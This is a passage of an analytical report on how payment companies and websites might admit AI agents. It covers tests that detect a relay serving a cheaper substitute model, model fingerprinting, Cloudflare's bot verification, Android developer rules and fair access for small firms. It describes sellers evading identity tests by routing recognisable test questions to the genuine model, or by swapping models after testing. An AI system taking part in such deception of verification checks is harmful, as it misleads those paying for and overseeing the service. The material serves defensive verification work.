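Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have a cheap method that needs only answers. It relies on the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. When somebody asks them to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, different models favour different options. The test goes like this:

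1. Put five such questions to the developer's own service, 1,000 times each, and store the answers.
2. Put the same questions to the suspect service, 50 times each.
3. For each question, calculate how likely a difference this large would be if both services ran the same model.
4. Combine the five results in a way that gives most weight to the strongest evidence, so that one revealing question can be enough.

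Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 recent models, with each one posing as each of the others. For the four they examined in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each test cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The test could even distinguish models from the same family, such as two versions of Claude.

A dishonest seller might use the cheaper model for only a fraction *π* of requests. The distribution of answers will then be (1 − *π*) times the advertised model's distribution plus *π* times the substitute's. The tester can look for the substitute and the value of *π* that best fit the answers. This method worked in simulations, and asking more questions improved the results.

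The method has limits when applied to agents. It needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and a change in instructions or settings can make an honest service fail. A seller that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers. An agent that orders gloves from a catalogue may also have no way to answer a test question about its favourite colour. The payment company would therefore need the dental firm to give it direct access to the model, with the same settings as the comparison copy.

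Zhang and colleagues tested two older methods on services whose real models they knew. The better one wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of the swaps. The other missed almost 19% of the swaps. Suppose 50 firms in 1,000 name the wrong model. The better method would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 29 honest firms, so nearly four flags in ten would be wrong. That error rate is too high for the payment company to act on a failed test automatically, but a failed test is a good reason to ask the firm for its contract with the model's supplier.

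Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee normal performance either. In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check at all three sellers, but its score on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% to 37%. The sellers may have been running the real model with its reasoning switched off to save money.

### Open-weight models

The measures for intermediaries work only if somebody in the chain knows the client and has something to lose. A firm can download an open-weight model, train it a bit more, rename it and run it on its own machines, without an account that a laboratory could close or a contract that a reseller could show.

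Testers can sometimes still recognise the model. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) test whether one model derives from another by making small changes to a question and comparing how each model's answers shift, since related models should shift in similar ways. On a standard set of models, this beat other methods that need no special training. It could have helped an outsider link Composer 2 to Kimi if Cursor's traffic hadn't contained the name. However, a match is only evidence that two models are related and doesn't prove that one derives from the other.

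A developer can also plant a mark in the model before releasing it. In tests reported in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept such marks after further training on two new datasets, and the marks also survived model compression. Services can use a mark only if the developer planted one and told them how to look for it. Distillation is an even harder case, because the new model may have a different base.

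An attacker turned away by every laboratory could still get capable help from an open-weight model. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation which found that one such model, Kimi K2.5, performed competitively with the leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

The dental firm has no reason to hide its Chinese model, and the payment company can compare the firm's copy with the published file. A firm that wants to hide its model can show the payment company an approved one during testing and switch afterwards, which the company can't reliably prevent from outside. The company can compare the agent's later purchases with those made in testing. It can also keep the cap below what the firm would forfeit, which protects the company whichever model the agent uses.

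## Fair access for small providers and self-run agents

The documents, tests and bonds an agent needs to get higher limits cost about the same for a firm with a hundred users as for one with a million. A payment company can therefore apply identical rules to everyone and still admit mostly large firms. Of the four applicants, the dental firm and the home user would be hurt most by this.

### What a $25 fee costs each user

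Google now requires Android app developers to verify their identity and pay a one-time $25 fee, according to Testers Community's *Google's Android Developer Verification* (2026). The table spreads that fee over firms of two sizes and adds two invented costs for comparison.

| One-off cost | Each user's share, with 100 users | Each user's share, with a million users |
|---|---|---|
| $25 registration fee | 25 cents | 0.0025 cents |
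| 20 hours of paperwork at $50 an hour | $10 | 0.1 cents |
| A $5,000 outside test of the agent | $50 | 0.5 cents |

The small firm pays 10,000 times as much per user in every row, but a cost of 25 cents per user wouldn't drive anyone out of business. Paperwork and testing are more likely to do that, especially if every service requires its own version. If ten services each required 20 hours of paperwork, the dental firm would spend $10,000, or about $167 for each of its 60 practices.

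A new firm also has no track record, and it can't build one until a service lets its agent in. The payment company's $50 starting cap solves this for payments, but a new firm can't get started with a service that requires experience before granting any access. Friedman and Resnick showed that newcomers have to accept somewhat worse terms wherever anyone can easily take a new name. That justifies a low starting limit, but not a condition that newcomers can't meet.

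Most schemes rely on a deployer to fill in a form, sign requests and answer complaints, but a home user's agent has no deployer.

### Cloudflare's admission rules

Cloudflare's directory of verified bots is probably the closest thing to a general scheme for admitting agents to websites, because the company screens traffic for about a fifth of all sites. In November 2025, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains and to serve a wide range of sites. Cloudflare required this because it looked for each bot in a sample of its traffic, where a small one might not show up.

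The dental agent places about 60 orders on a working day. At ten page requests per order, it makes 600 requests a day, all to three suppliers, so it would have failed both tests just for being small. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, complained that Cloudflare also dropped bots from the list when they had little or no traffic.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, which sets out the current rules, lists no minimum. A bot has to identify itself reliably, for instance with a Web Bot Auth signature, and behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping its request rate reasonable. Cloudflare can remove a bot if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or if its operator leaves a security hole unpatched. Operators need only a free account to apply, and Cloudflare gives away software for signing requests, according to its *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified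 Bots Program* (2025).

Verified bots are no longer guaranteed access to a site. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced in July 2026 that Cloudflare would keep blocking unverified bots by default but would admit verified ones only in categories the site allows. Since 15 September, websites new to Cloudflare have by default blocked all agents, whoever made them, from pages with adverts. Site owners can change this setting, but a large company is much better placed than the dental firm to persuade them to.

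In August 2025, Cloudflare began recognising "signed agents", its term for agents directed by many different users. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first four as ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose. Goose is an open-source program designed to run on the user's own computer, so self-run agents aren't excluded in principle. But somebody has to hold the signing key, and if the makers of such a program put the same key in every copy, anyone who downloaded it could extract the key and impersonate every other copy. Home users would therefore have to send requests through a platform that signs them, or register their own domain and key.

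Until recently, bot operators who applied to Cloudflare might hear nothing back. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that operators described the process as a "black box". Since 28 August 2026, Cloudflare has promised to show applicants why it rejected an application and how to fix it. In October, however, Cloudflare's documentation still said that the dashboard doesn't show the reason and that applicants should contact support. One of these accounts is presumably out of date. Software now does most of the checking because yearly applications have grown about sevenfold since 2023. Cloudflare has published no target for how long a review should take, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) points out.

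### The gatekeeper complaint

Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, object that Cloudflare alone decides which AI bots count as offending. They worry that it might block a new crawler that competes with one of its partners. They put Cloudflare's share of the bot protection market at over 82%, and at one point wrongly describe this as 82% of the web. Cloudflare serves a fifth of websites, which is still a lot for a small firm to lose access to. Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status "a deterrent with teeth", but losing that status by mistake would do just as much harm.

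Nemethi thinks the signatures themselves are a good idea, but objects that new and niche agents start at a disadvantage if the most widely accepted sign of good conduct comes from one company's list.

Cloudflare's solution is to let anyone publish a registry of the kind Guerreiro and colleagues describe. *Beyond IP lists* (2025), Cloudflare's original proposal, describes each registry as a plain text file and allows a website to import several. A dental trade association could list the ordering agents it had checked, and the glove supplier could admit every agent on that list.

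This makes it easier for a site to stop relying on Cloudflare's judgement, but few small shops will look for registries when they already have a default setting. The proposal would do more for newcomers if Cloudflare accepted some outside lists by default.

In its slides for a November 2025 IETF meeting, the group behind Web Bot Auth listed easy deployment for small websites and avoiding choke points among the constraints on any design. In a later draft on possible uses, Nottingham reports a concern that all bots might eventually have to authenticate, which would make new ones harder to introduce and could concentrate some markets.

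### Google's rule for Android developers

Google announced its Android developer verification rule in August 2025 to "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors" (Google, *Android developer verification timeline*). The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), it covers apps from seven stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, and Google plans to extend it worldwide in 2027.

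Android developer verification applies to phones that Google has certified. F-Droid, a store for free software, says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

There are three ways around the rule. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying the fee or showing government ID. Anyone can install an unregistered app from a computer using a developer tool called adb. The phone's owner can also turn on a special setting, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google intends the delay to thwart scammers who pressure victims into installing malicious apps.

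The campaign Keep Android Open objects to the fee, the ID check, Google's terms, and having to list every app in advance. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, and more than 30 other organisations signed an open letter against the rule. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) warns that registering legal names puts some developers in danger. This objection is serious because someone who writes an app for dissidents has good reason not to give their passport to a company that a court can order to hand it over.

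The campaign overstates its case when it claims that nobody will be able to develop Android apps without registering, because there are three exceptions. But a business can't survive on a limit of 20 devices, and few customers will wait a day to try an unknown app. Established developers had much less to do, since Google automatically registered 99% of the apps in its own store, according to its *Android developer verification*.

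The 20-device exemption would suit home users' agents well, because it limits the harm without anyone having to check who the developer is. The owner's right to override the rule is harder to apply to agents, because a bad agent can also hurt the shop, while someone who insists on installing a bad app mostly hurts themselves.

### When banks drop whole classes of customer

De-risking is when banks stop serving a whole class of customers instead of checking each one. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money lost the most, so the banks were responding partly to real risks.

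Many of the people who lost service had done nothing wrong. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of Belize's nine banks still had full correspondent services. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of the firms that handled most of the money Somalis in the United States sent home. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported banking problems such as delayed transfers or closed accounts.

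Anti-money-laundering rules didn't require banks to drop whole groups of customers. The Financial Action Task Force said in 2014 that banks should judge customers case by case. But the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers, and that banks didn't earn enough from small customers in difficult places to justify the cost of checking them.

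The same could easily happen to agents. Suppose the payment company keeps 0.3% of what agents spend. The dental firm's 15,600 orders a year, at $60 each, earn the company about $2,800, so it can afford a $200 staff review. A home user who spends $300 a month earns it $10.80 a year, so the same review would take more than 18 years to pay for itself. The company could increase its profits by refusing every home user, even if it believed they were all honest.

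### A right to a basic allowance

One legal response to de-risking is the EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, which gives any consumer living legally in the EU the right to a basic bank account. A bank can refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, but it must normally give the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain. The right covers only consumers, so it would not help the dental firm.

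A payment company could treat its own $50 tier the same way, granting it to any agent unless there is a particular reason to refuse. If one newcomer in 100 stole the full $50 before the company noticed, the tier would cost an average of 50 cents per newcomer.

### Free identification on the model of Let's Encrypt

The tier still needs a cheap way to recognise an agent when it returns. Websites had a similar problem until December 2015, when a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt opened to the public. Certificates for web encryption used to cost money and take some manual work. With Let's Encrypt, the website's software requests a certificate, puts a code at a particular address on the site to prove that it controls the domain, and receives the certificate free. The software then renews the certificate automatically every few months.

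The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted rose from about 40% in late 2015 to around 80% by 2020. Let's Encrypt contributed to this rise, but browser warnings also helped.

The service also made certificates cheap for criminals. In March 2017 The SSL Store, which sells certificates, counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates for domains with "PayPal" in the name, and estimated from a sample that about 97% of them belonged to phishing sites. The company had a commercial interest in that finding, but Let's Encrypt has never claimed to check whether a site is legitimate.

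A free ID for agents would have the same limits, so the payment company would still have to check who owns the dental firm.

The home user may need even less checking, because a bank has already checked the person behind the agent. If that bank signs for the user, as the card issuer does in Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the payment company can reuse the check the bank paid for. People without a bank account would need another route, such as a prepaid balance.

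A home user might not need to give a name when their agent browses the web. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that an organisation called an anchor check each agent against a published policy and give it a credential. The agent can then prove to any website that it holds one of the anchor's credentials without revealing which one. Because the site can't tell the holders apart, it has to give the home user the same limit as any large company that uses the anchor.

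To get this fairness, the site gives up the ability to block a particular agent or review its conduct. An agent might also collect several credentials if registration is cheap. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a general version of this trade-off: a system can be decentralised, anonymous and accountable in any combination of two, but not all three. A site can probably give up some accountability when agents are only reading public pages, but a payment company can't, if only because sanctions law requires it to know whom it is serving.

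### Portable records and shared certificates

If the dental firm wanted to work with a second payment company, the first could give the firm a signed summary of its record (10,000 payments, one incident, and the dates), so it wouldn't have to start again at $50 a day. But the first company has little reason to help a client leave, so the right to a summary would probably have to come from a contract or a law. The EU's payment rules already let the firm show its account history to a licensed third party, but that history might not include disputes.

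Firms would show only their best summaries, so the second company should ask which services a firm has used and treat a missing summary as missing information. It should also ignore summaries from services it doesn't know, since a fraudster could set up a fake service to write them. An error in a summary could follow a firm from one company to the next, as wrong MATCH entries do, so the firm needs a way to correct the original summary.

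Sharing test results could save more money. If ten services accepted the same $5,000 test, the dental firm would pay about $83 per practice instead of $833. A certifier could lower that price further by charging according to a firm's revenue, if its large clients were willing to pay more. But one careless certifier could let a bad agent into all ten services, so each service should still retest a few agents itself and start newcomers on low limits.

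### Reasons and appeals

American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. A service that refuses an agent could do the same and automate part of the process. Nottingham (2025) points out that a blocked program currently gets no explanation, and that a site could send one with the refusal once bots sign their requests. If the dental firm's key had expired, its software could renew the key and try again within seconds.

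Whether explaining a refusal helps fraudsters get through, as critics usually object, depends on the reason given. "Your company number doesn't match the register" mostly helps honest applicants, because a fraudster can't easily change the register. "You opened four accounts from the same computer" would help the fraudster, so the company refusing access could say only that it suspects linked accounts and ask for proof of ownership. Sometimes the law also forbids an explanation. For example, an American bank can't tell a customer that it has reported the customer's payments as suspicious.

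The person who hears an appeal should not be the one who made the decision, and MATCH falls short of this. If 100 firms a year appealed and each case took an hour at $50, the payment company would spend $5,000. It would also learn which of its rules repeatedly lead to mistakes. Small firms need quick decisions more than elaborate ones, because the dental firm could lose its practices to a competitor during a three-month review.

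### Nationality and the users' own traits

Suppose that 2% of applicants from one country are fraudsters, compared with 1% from everywhere else. If the payment company refused everyone from that country because of this difference, it would turn away 980 honest people out of every 1,000 applicants to stop 20 dishonest ones. If it let all 1,000 in at the lowest tier, the 20 could steal $1,000 in total on the first day, or about a dollar for each honest applicant admitted.

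The law restricts some of these refusals. US lenders may not discriminate by national origin, but this rule usually doesn't cover an agent's spending limit, because the limit isn't usually a loan. EU banks may not discriminate by nationality against consumers who live legally in the EU and want a payment account. Sanctions are the main exception, but an Iranian passport doesn't by itself prove that someone living in Toronto is under sanctions.

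A rule can also exclude people without mentioning nationality. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and most of them live in poor countries. Cloudflare warns that anonymous credentials could have a similar effect, because an issuer that accepts only devices with approved hardware would exclude people with older devices. A requirement to have an Apple or Google account would exclude others.

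The payment company can use its own results to check whether it is unintentionally applying a stricter standard to users from one country. It may be doing so if the home users it admits from that country have far fewer disputes than those it admits from elsewhere. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the groups may buy different things, but a large gap is a good reason to check which rule causes it.

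### How much fraud an easy entrance can bear

Fraudsters look for the channels with the weakest checks. When Google announced the Android rule, it said it had found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from the open internet as in apps from its own store. This is a strong warning about unchecked channels, but Google also scans the apps in its store, so identity checks can't explain all of the difference.

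An entry tier will therefore attract a higher share of fraudsters than the general pool of applicants, particularly if other services are stricter. The payment company can work out what share it can afford. An honest home user brings in $10.80 a year, and a thief caught within a day steals $50. If the company always caught thieves that quickly, the tier would cover its losses in the first year until about 18% of newcomers were thieves. If it took ten days, each thief could steal $500, and the tier would start losing money at about 2%. The company can therefore do more to keep the tier open by catching thefts early than by asking every newcomer for another document.
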